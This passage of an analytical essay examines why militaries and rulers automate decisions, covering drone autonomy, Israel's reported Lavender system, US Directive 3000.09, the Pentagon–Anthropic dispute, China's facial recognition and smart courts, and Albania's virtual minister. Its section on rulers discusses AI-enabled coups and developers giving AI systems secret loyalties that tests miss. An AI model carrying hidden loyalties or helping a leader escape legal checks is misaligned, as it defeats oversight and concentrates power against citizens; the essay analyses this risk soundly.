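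Both sides also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming cannot affect the cable, so the pilot stays in control until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but its wide use suggests that soldiers mainly want the drone to reach its target, and will keep choosing the target themselves if they can. The enemy creates the problem by jamming, which requires transmitters but no AI.

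### Too few people

According to CSIS, one strike with a first-person-view drone, which the pilot steers through its camera, typically takes three to six people. Besides the pilot, someone watches the sensor feeds, an engineer prepares the payload and a commander decides whether to attack. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them a month, so the supply of crews limits how much either army can do.

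Suppose a unit has 60 people and each drone needs five, so the unit can fly 12 drones at once. If software flew the drones and each person supervised ten, the same 60 people could operate 600. But if all ten of a supervisor's drones found targets within the same minute, the supervisor would have about six seconds for each decision. Their control would be only nominal, even though the unit had never decided to remove people from its decisions.

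Software can also save labour without choosing targets. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, began in 2016 as a digital map volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas. It now combines drone video, satellite images and civilians' reports, and helps units keep their drones out of one another's way.

Armed forces also want to protect their soldiers, which is a separate motive. After an American F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. Such rescues are a strong reason to take people out of the cockpit but a weak one to take them out of the decision, since a pilot on the ground can still choose the target.

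An army short of crews, like a benefit office with a queue, has more work than its people can handle. The shortage can arise in peacetime, when the army competes with civilian employers for recruits, and fighting makes it worse. The more drones an enemy has, the more crews the army needs, whether or not those drones have pilots.

### More targets

The best-known case of using automation to produce more targets comes from Gaza, though the facts are disputed. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to rate how likely individual Palestinians were to be militants. At its peak, Lavender had reportedly marked up to 37,000 people. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was male. They also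 said the army had manually checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90% accurate.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour each, the review would take more than 18 years of full-time work. If 10% of the classifications were wrong, Lavender would have marked about 3,700 people by mistake. This is not an estimate of how many people the army attacked by mistake, because the number of marked people changed over time and the army did not attack all of them.

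The army replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict more over how officers used the software than over what it did. If officers approve whoever ranks highest in a database, they are using it as a target list. The officers spoke anonymously, and the army had legal and diplomatic reasons to deny their account. Outsiders cannot determine which account is accurate without access to the system and the records of individual strikes.

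The officers attributed the reliance on Lavender to pressure from superiors, who kept demanding targets after the army had struck those it already had. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a different AI system had produced 100 a day during the fighting in 2021. Hamas had nothing comparable, so a race to automate does not explain this demand.

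The United States has also used AI to speed up a campaign against a weaker opponent. Anthropic's language model, Claude, reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many officers would have been working in parallel. Early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled a military facility. Old data can mislead human planners just as easily, but they are more likely to notice the error if they have more time.

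### What American policy requires

American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. The Department of Defense issued its main directive on the subject, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Just Security, this does not mean constant control. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation.

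Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. It is operator-supervised if someone can watch and stop it, as with Phalanx in automatic mode. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

The boundary between human and machine decisions can be unclear. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a commander sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the swarm pursues and attacks them individually, it is uncertain whether the commander's original decision still covers each attack.

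Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second senior review takes place before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research. The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from these reviews:

- Semi-autonomous weapons.
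- Operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones, on the same condition about targets.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review, though not the legal review, in cases of "urgent military need".

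The exemptions for defensive weapons have the same rationale as Phalanx, which is that people have too little time to respond. The waiver is broader. It allows the Pentagon to skip senior review when military pressure is strongest, which is also when officials are most likely to underestimate the danger. The directive does not ban offensive autonomous weapons that pass review. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was keeping quiet about its reviews, so the public cannot tell how strict they are.

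The directive's history gives some evidence of what drives policy. The original aimed to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters its timing was "driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy", because the department must reissue, update or cancel directives every ten years. He also described the changes as relatively minor, according to Breaking Defense. The Arms Control Association thought the new text was meant to make autonomous weapons easier to advance by clarifying the review process. Both can be right, since developers are more likely to seek approval when they know whom to ask.

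A weapon may also be capable of more autonomy than its user allows. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still had to approve each attack. Anduril kept this requirement even though it had competitors.

### The order to rewrite the directive

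On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, reported that the memorandum also bars companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though it may have finished one without releasing it. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the latest public statement of the rules, and any account of the changes would be guesswork.

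CSIS wants the update to cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. Suppose a program combines drone video and radio intercepts, picks 40 vehicles and assigns a drone to each, and a soldier presses a button to launch all 40. If pressing the button counted as selecting the targets, the drones would count as semi-autonomous, even though the program had made every important choice. CSIS argues that such a program should count as an autonomous weapon if it can act without further human intervention.

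A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the directive maintains this principle. The directive's 2023 text does not require this. Officials may follow a stricter practice than their rules require, but they could relax it without publishing anything.

According to CSIS, the annual reviews are meant to keep pace with advances in AI. This ties American policy to what machines can do, even in years when no enemy has become more dangerous.

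### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced it on 30 September 2026. He presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting, and drew on Ukraine's experience (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

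An internal Pentagon memorandum of 30 November set the timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command. The Pentagon planned to issue guidance on career fields for robotics by 4 December, consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, and send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The command needs legislation, but under the memorandum the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act in time (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

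Planned funding has grown even faster than the organisation. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys drones for several services, started in late 2025 with $225 million. CSIS puts the fiscal year 2027 budget request for it at roughly $54 billion, 240 times as much. Congress may approve less, and much of the money would buy unmanned vehicles that people still control. But a request of that size gives officers and manufacturers a strong interest in the programme's success.

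The new career fields may influence decisions for longer than the budget does. Rosen's account of military innovation gives a large role to the politics of promotion, and Hegseth said he wanted career paths for "a new generation of autonomous warfighters". Officers on those paths will have reason to argue for autonomous systems even if the threat recedes. Officers in existing careers can have reason to resist them. The US Navy landed an experimental unmanned jet on an aircraft carrier in 2013, but in 2016 it changed its planned carrier-based strike drone into a tanker. Pilots' interests may have contributed, although the navy also needed tankers.

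The command's mission statement includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than one's own side does. A Patriot interceptor costs several million dollars and a Shahed attack drone costs tens of thousands. If the interceptor costs $4 million and the drone $40,000, the defender spends as much on one shot as the attacker does on 100 drones. This budget pressure comes directly from the enemy, whereas at a benefit office it comes from a treasury's demand for savings.

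### Russia, Ukraine and China

Russia's official definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out some of the systems that critics fear most. In a 2022 working paper for United Nations talks, Russia defined these weapons as fully autonomous unmanned devices "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any operator involvement. The V2U, an attack drone that destroys itself on impact, could count as ordnance and so might fall outside the definition. Russia also argues that existing law is sufficient.

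CSIS attributes Russia's lead in autonomy partly to its freedom from Western ethical and regulatory limits. But American rules allow offensive autonomous weapons after review, so they explain less of the gap than CSIS suggests. Ukraine also jams Russian drones every day, which gives Russian forces an immediate reason to experiment that American forces in peacetime lack. Russia has effectively shelved a twenty-year-old project for a central command network in favour of tools that front-line units asked for, so the pressure for autonomy in Russia seems to come from soldiers' needs as much as from the leadership's ambitions.

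Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, told the Associated Press in 2023 that fully autonomous drones were a "logical and inevitable next step". But in Ukraine's best-documented practice, a person still chooses the target before software takes over. If an enemy's automation forced armed forces to remove people from decisions, Ukraine would probably be among the first to do so, because it faces Russia's V2U drone and has fewer soldiers than Russia. Ukraine may be holding back more because of concerns about reliability than on principle, since a drone that chooses the wrong target close to the front can kill Ukrainian troops.

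China has called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. Its 2018 position paper listed five characteristics, including that nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started and that it can evolve beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon. Phalanx would fall outside the definition because its crew can switch it off.

Chinese military writers are less cautious than the diplomats. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania describes strategists who expect combat to become too fast for humans to follow. These writings are forecasts, and China has not fought a major war since 1979, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese commanders would delegate in combat. Still, Chinese forecasts and American plans give each country's strategists a reason to worry about the other.

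### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove limits on military AI that Anthropic, a private company, wanted to keep. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

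Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Pentagon officials objected to a supplier restricting uses that the law allows. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception, and he saw this as giving the company an approval role in operations. He also feared that Anthropic might alter or disable its model during a war. A commander cannot safely depend on software that a supplier might withdraw during a battle. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the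 government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a deployed model.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or to use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

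The courts have disagreed. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but doubted that officials sincerely feared sabotage, because the day after the designation Michael had written that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

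On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree. The request still appears to be pending, so the Pentagon can continue removing Claude from its systems.

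The case contradicts a simple version of the market view, since a state body pressed for fewer restrictions and a firm resisted at great commercial risk. But competition gave the Pentagon much of its leverage. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and the rival firm OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. This fits Chiang's prediction that customers will prefer an AI that does not refuse. Anthropic now argues that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

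The dispute is weaker evidence that the Pentagon wanted to take people out of lethal decisions. The Pentagon's stated aim was to decide for itself how to use what it bought, and it could have objected to Anthropic's terms for that reason even if it intended to keep a human involved in every lethal decision. However, it did refuse to be bound by a contract that would have prohibited using Claude in lethal autonomous warfare.

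### How much the enemy explains

Most of the systems described here would probably exist even if no enemy had automated a decision. Armed forces adopted Phalanx to stop fast missiles, software for the last stretch of a drone's flight to cope with jamming, and Lavender, if the officers' account is right, to meet demands from Israeli commanders. Having an enemy explains a great deal of military automation, but competition with an enemy that automates explains much less so far. That could change as drone swarms spread and each side has to respond at the speed of the other's software.

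Pressure from the enemy best explains why armed forces automate decisions when a person would be too slow or out of contact. These decisions are often narrow, such as whether to shoot at an incoming missile or how to reach a tank that a pilot has already chosen. Workload better explains why they automate the choice of whom to attack, since officers could take longer over it if their superiors accepted fewer strikes. That choice also takes more judgement, because a militant in a city is harder to recognise than a missile heading for a ship.

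Budgets and careers probably have more influence on how widely and how fast armies adopt these systems. The evidence for their influence is thinner, because the new American command does not yet exist and the largest budget is only a request. American leaders also cite Ukraine and foreign rivals to justify both the command and the budget, and nobody can clearly tell a real lesson from a useful argument for more money.

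An agreement between rivals to keep people in control would therefore relieve only some of the pressure. Even if both sides honored it, an army with too few analysts and a commander demanding 100 targets a day would still have a reason to let software choose the targets.

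## Whether rulers automate to depend on fewer people

A ruler's orders take effect only if other people carry them out. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow needed the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was holding out. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting. Unarmed officials can resist too. In 2019, someone inside the Chinese political establishment gave the *New York Times* about 400 pages of internal documents on mass detention in Xinjiang.

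Disloyalty of this kind goes beyond ordinary agency loss because it can remove a ruler from power as well as undermine a policy. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could end rulers' dependence on other people, because machines loyal to one person could do the work of soldiers and civil servants without striking, leaking or refusing to shoot. The argument also applies to elected leaders, since a president who wanted to stay in office illegally would need many people to cooperate.

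Forethought's scenario requires AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought also expects officials and the public to insist that government AI follow the law as well as the leader's orders. But it worries that a leader who pushes hard enough may get systems that put the leader first.

### An army strong enough to depose its ruler

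An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to depose one, a problem political scientists call the *guardianship dilemma*. Rulers have often responded by splitting their forces, promoting relatives or rotating commanders, which tends to make the army worse at fighting.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that the standard reasoning is flawed because officers who overthrow the government must then defeat the state's enemies themselves. A strong foreign threat can therefore make officers more loyal.

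Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose ruling the country is worth 10 to the officers and loyal service is worth 4. A coup succeeds 60% of the time, and a failed coup leaves them with nothing. Without a foreign enemy, a coup is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so they rebel. Now suppose there is an enemy that a united army would defeat 80% of the time, but an army weakened by a coup would defeat only 40% of the time, and that losing to it also leaves the officers with nothing. Loyalty is then worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and a coup is worth 0.6 × 0.4 × 10 = 2.4, so they stay loyal. Without an enemy, a ruler could prevent the coup by making loyal service worth more than 6.

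If this is right, rulers who automate because they fear their own officers should be most eager to do so when no foreign enemy threatens them. The view that rivalry between states drives automation implies that rulers should be most eager when they face a foreign threat.

An army can also betray a ruler by staying in its barracks during an uprising. Professional officers often keep their posts under the next government, so they may see little reason to fight for the current one. Automated forces have no careers to protect, so they could give a ruler military strength without either danger, provided that they obeyed.

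Developers could break that condition by giving AI systems secret loyalties that tests fail to detect, a risk Forethought warns about. Automation also reduces the number of people a plot needs, which makes it easier to keep secret. If each member independently has a 10% chance of exposing the plot, a group of 20 stays secret about 12% of the time and a group of three about 73%. A ruler who replaced a division of soldiers with machines might therefore face less danger from generals but more from a few engineers.

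Military robots still need many people. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) describes a Ukrainian assault near Lyptsi in December 2024 in which ground robots and drones overran Russian positions with no Ukrainians on the battlefield. Soldiers piloted the machines remotely and could have refused. Severini argues that robotic warfare is moving the source of state power from citizens to firms. Firms can also refuse, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude.

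### Oil states and the "intelligence curse"

Rulers also depend on people for money, which is why Kulveit and colleagues draw the comparison with rentier states. Some writers on AI extend the comparison, arguing that governments and companies that earn their income from AI lose the incentive to pay for schools, health care or wages, because healthier and better-educated people no longer bring them more revenue. They call this the *intelligence curse* and expect it to be stronger than the effect of oil, because oil runs out and a ruler with oil income still needs officials and soldiers.

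Oil states are poor evidence that rulers dismiss people they no longer need. In Kuwait, roughly four in five citizens with jobs work for the state. Oil income lets the government employ more citizens than its work requires, and their salaries give them a reason to support it. The comparison with oil states is therefore better evidence that people will lose bargaining power to automation than that they will lose their posts.

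Even the effect on political power is disputed. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner describe a large literature that links oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth, but conclude that scholars have mistaken the results of particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide effect. Starting conditions may matter more than the resource. In a model described by Princeton University, resource-rich regions can end up either with weak institutions and an economy that depends on the resource, or with strong institutions and a diversified economy. Regions with more human and social capital before extraction begins are much more likely to reach the better outcome, although a fall in commodity prices can push even a diversified region into a dependence that is hard to escape.

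Norway, a stable democracy with a capable bureaucracy before it found oil, fits the model. If the same holds for AI, established democracies have less to fear than the analogy suggests. But AI might replace voters as workers, soldiers or officials, which Norway's oil did not do. The analogy between oil income and AI income is also weak. Oil stays in the ground until somebody extracts it, whereas an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its competitors and may earn little lasting profit for a government to tax.

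Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths per 1,000 live births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generous welfare in oil-rich autocracies to rulers' fear of revolt. If they are right, AI would harm citizens most by making their revolt less of a threat, even if the state still needed some of the work they do.

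### Unrest and facial recognition in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether Chinese local governments buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology then reduces it. Among almost three million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019, they identified 28,023 that police forces and other public security bodies had awarded to facial-recognition firms. They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, using a database of events extracted from news reports. They then compared each prefecture (a unit between a province and a county) with itself over time, adjusting for nationwide changes in each quarter.

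When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. On the paper's figures, that is roughly 18 more events and 0.7 more contracts. The average prefecture had only 2.4 events a quarter, so a very large rise in unrest was followed by a modest rise in purchases. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, which suggests that governments were reacting to it.

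Some other local change, such as rapid growth, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which can affect whether people gather. An algorithm chose the best predictors of local unrest from 18 weather variables, their combinations and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Unrest predicted this way raised later purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Weather by itself, without unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases, so storm damage or disrupted budgets are unlikely to explain the result.

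Measuring whether facial recognition reduces unrest was harder, because the places with the most unrest buy the most of it. Beraja and colleagues tested whether the same weather, of a kind that favours unrest, led to less unrest in prefectures that already owned more facial recognition. Owning one standard deviation more reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, and combining the technology with high-resolution cameras reduced the effect by at least half. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which counts against the explanation that well-run prefectures both buy more technology and have less unrest. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it is significant only at the 10% level.

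The finding on staff bears most directly on dependence. A year after a police department bought the technology, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of its recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. Rulers depend on patrol officers to disperse crowds, and those officers might refuse. But lower hiring does not show that the whole force shrank, and a department that only wanted to save money would have done the same. The department also still needed desk staff to analyse what the software found.

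The purchases also followed unrest among citizens, not disloyalty among the police. A police department in Fujian province, quoted in Lawfare, described the goal of its cameras as "controlling and managing people". The study is therefore better evidence that officials use AI to watch the public than that they use it to depend less on their own staff.

Software may soon identify government critics who have never joined a protest. Ryan (2026), in *When the Guardrails Come Off*, quotes a warning by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that capable AI could give a government "a complete list of anyone who disagrees" with it. One government's spending on control can also make it easier for others to automate, because they can buy such tools too. Beraja and colleagues found that firms developed about ten more software products in the two years after a public security contract that followed unrest, and became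 three times as likely to start exporting.

### Chinese judges and their software

China's "smart courts" apply software to the work of judges, whose independence could be inconvenient to a ruler. Courts have digitised filing, evidence and transcripts, and many judges have tools that search for similar cases. In some provinces, the software also flags draft judgments that depart too far from those cases. In 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing an article by the head of the Supreme People's Court's information centre, that judges had to consult the system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation.

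But in December of that year, the Supreme People's Court issued rules that bar AI from deciding cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use AI results only for reference, may stop using AI at any time, and remain responsible for their judgments.

The rule keeps a judge involved in the decision but doesn't guarantee more than nominal control. Suppose a judge decides 230 cases a year, the software flags one in ten, and defending a flagged judgment takes two hours. A judge who ruled independently would then spend 46 hours a year defending judgments and might also get into trouble with the court's leadership. Many judges would save the time by keeping their rulings close to the average. If the average was wrong, they would still be responsible, which resembles Elish's moral crumple zone.

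Workload explains part of the courts' interest in automation. A reform in the mid-2010s cut the number of judges from about 210,000 to 120,000 while caseloads were rising. The courts also had a problem with inconsistent and sometimes corrupt judgments, and a defendant benefits if a sentence no longer depends on which judge hears the case.

How well the tools work is less clear. In *Automating Fairness?*, Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021) found that the data were incomplete and the algorithms often untested. They warned that the software could weaken judges' authority and give the state new blind spots about its own officials.

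Party leaders may have their own reason to keep judges. In politically sensitive cases, party committees can tell a court what outcome they want. A judge can comply quietly, whereas software that treated similar cases alike would flag the result as an anomaly. This motive is inferred, but it fits an arrangement in which software standardises ordinary cases and leaders can still instruct judges in sensitive ones.

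### Chinese officers and the party

Some analysts expect the Chinese military to automate sooner than other militaries because its leaders distrust their officers. The distrust is well documented. Dennis Blasko, a retired American army officer, has collected criticisms from the Chinese military press, including the "five incapables", a slogan about commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces.

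The criticisms concern commanders' competence, whereas the expulsions concerned corruption and perhaps loyalty. Software could help a weak commander by giving advice, which would leave the commander in charge. It would help with corruption or disloyalty only if it replaced commanders, and the engineers behind it could be corrupt or disloyal too.

The counter-argument is that the Chinese Communist Party controls the military through people. Most units have a political commissar alongside the commander, and a party committee takes the important decisions. The party can promote, indoctrinate, investigate or imprison officers, but it cannot do any of this to a program. A system that acted faster than a party committee could meet would weaken the committee as well as the commander. Sam Bresnick reviewed Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that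 Chinese defence experts also doubted whether AI was trustworthy enough for combat.

The public record fits the counter-argument slightly better. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi gives up no power by affirming this, because he would be the human in control. The statement is little evidence of how much discretion a battery commander will keep. Neither argument has been tested in a war.

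### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced a virtual minister called Diella to oversee public procurement. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported his claim that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. Rama was unusually open about proposing software because officials could not be trusted. He was also addressing the European Union, which Albania hopes to join by 2030, as the country is under pressure to reduce corruption.

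Diella had started in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website. It was still a chatbot five months after the appointment, according to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026). An Albanian IT expert told Shehu that there was no public evidence that Diella made decisions on its own. The actor whose face and voice the government had used for Diella was suing because she had agreed to their use only for a website assistant.

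Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built and runs Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, and that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. The allegations remain unproven, but they illustrate why software alone cannot make procurement incorruptible. People still have to write the criteria, supply the data and maintain the system, and a bidder who once had to bribe several evaluation committees might now need to bribe only one administrator.

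The government still plans to use AI in tenders. The Media and Information Agency's undated page *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* gave the autumn of the following year as the target. On 7 October 2026 the economy minister promised a start that autumn, according to Abc News' *“Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* (2026). Rama has since announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, and said procurement would get its own administration, according to 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. None of these accounts describes a tender that software decided. For now, Albania appears to be adding both virtual assistants and a new administration staffed by people.

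### Plans in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has more money and fewer political obstacles. In June 2025 its prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National AI System" would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, has budgeted 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) for a strategy that aims to automate all government processes by 2027. In 2026 the federal government set a target of running half of its sectors, services and operations within two years on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

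The official reasons for automating are speed, efficiency and better services. The rulers may also want to automate because it reduces the government's need for foreigners, who make up roughly nine in ten residents. But they have not given that as their purpose, and oil income has long allowed them to hire whomever they need.

These targets are hard to check because "half of services" could mean that agents decide half of all cases, or that half of services use an agent somewhere, perhaps to read a form before an official decides. Only the first would remove many people from decisions. The cabinet post is easier to interpret. An adviser has no vote, so the ministers keep their formal authority while software gets a regular chance to influence them.

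### Replacing the American civil service

Schneier and Sanders (2025) make the clearest argument that automating officials would concentrate power, in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*. They were responding to reports about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the US cost-cutting group led by Elon Musk. An unnamed official had told the *Washington Post* that DOGE ultimately wanted to replace "the human workforce with machines".

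Schneier and Sanders note that laws never fully determine what a government does, so presidents, appointees and civil servants all use discretion. Civil servants are numerous and most outlast the president they work for, which makes sudden changes difficult. A president who wants an agency to behave differently has to persuade or replace thousands of people, but could change an automated agency by editing its instructions. A single edit might lead immigration officers to investigate a different group, or regulators to ignore a favoured company.

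They acknowledge that this could help democracy, since voters who elect a new government generally want it to be able to act, and civil servants can obstruct a lawful policy as well as an illegal order. But software that removes resistance to lawful policies would probably also remove resistance to illegal orders, unless Congress or the courts could inspect and block changes to its instructions. Congress may also find it harder to enforce its intentions if no official is left to report that an agency is ignoring them.

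The US federal staff reductions of 2025 did not follow this scenario. Roughly 300,000 people left federal jobs that year, mostly through resignation and retirement, and software was ready to take over the work of only a few of them. The government lost the staff first and then looked for software to help it cope. By November, the head of the federal personnel office said that DOGE no longer existed as a central body.

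Some decisions did come closer to the scenario. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had used a language model to flag more than 2,000 Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for possible cancellation. The program read only the beginning of each contract and sometimes got its value badly wrong. The engineer said other people had checked the results. So a small group could review an entire department's contracts in days, without relying on the officials who knew what the contracts were for.

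### Who stays in the loop

In these cases, leaders mostly try to change what their subordinates do while keeping the final say. Chinese judges have to work with software that compares their judgments, while party leaders do not. The Emirati cabinet takes advice from a system that cannot outvote it, and Rama can dismiss Diella at any time. This fits the expectation that internal pressure to automate decisions does not reach the top leaders.

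Less evidence supports the stronger claim that leaders automate to depend on fewer people. Albania's leaders openly distrust officials, but the software has not replaced those officials. In China, where the effects are best measured, leaders automated because of unrest among citizens. No ruler has yet replaced enough soldiers or police to stay in power without their cooperation.

If a ruler did stay in control, power would become more concentrated, and most other people would still be disempowered. A soldier who can no longer refuse an order and a citizen whose strike no longer matters have lost influence, whether it went to a president or a program. Kulveit and colleagues separate the two possibilities to ask whether anyone would remain in control. The answer affects which remedies could work. Courts or rivals can sometimes remove a dictator, but removing a president who only approves what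 the systems propose would change very little.

Concentration of power could still lead to the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Officials who can leak information or refuse orders can also tell a leader that a system is failing. Australian ministers had such officials and still received false assurances about Robodebt. A ruler who had replaced them all would have to rely on the software itself to find out whether it was working.

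## Whether public institutions can keep people deciding

If the pressure to automate comes from markets, public bodies should be able to stop automating at a point where firms cannot. Nuclear command is a hard test of this, because a government has no market competitor there but may face a nuclear-armed rival.

### The crew in the Perimeter bunker

Podvig (2025) writes in *False alarms and incidents* that in the early years of the Soviet missile forces, the General Staff sent launch orders to missile units over the general-purpose military communication system. A surprise attack that killed the leaders or cut the lines could therefore have prevented retaliation. The Soviet Union responded by building Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985.

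Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describes how the Dead Hand system was meant to work. Sensors monitored for the flash, tremors and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If the order to retaliate came, command missiles would climb about 50 kilometres and broadcast launch codes to the surviving intercontinental missiles, which would take off even if their crews were dead.

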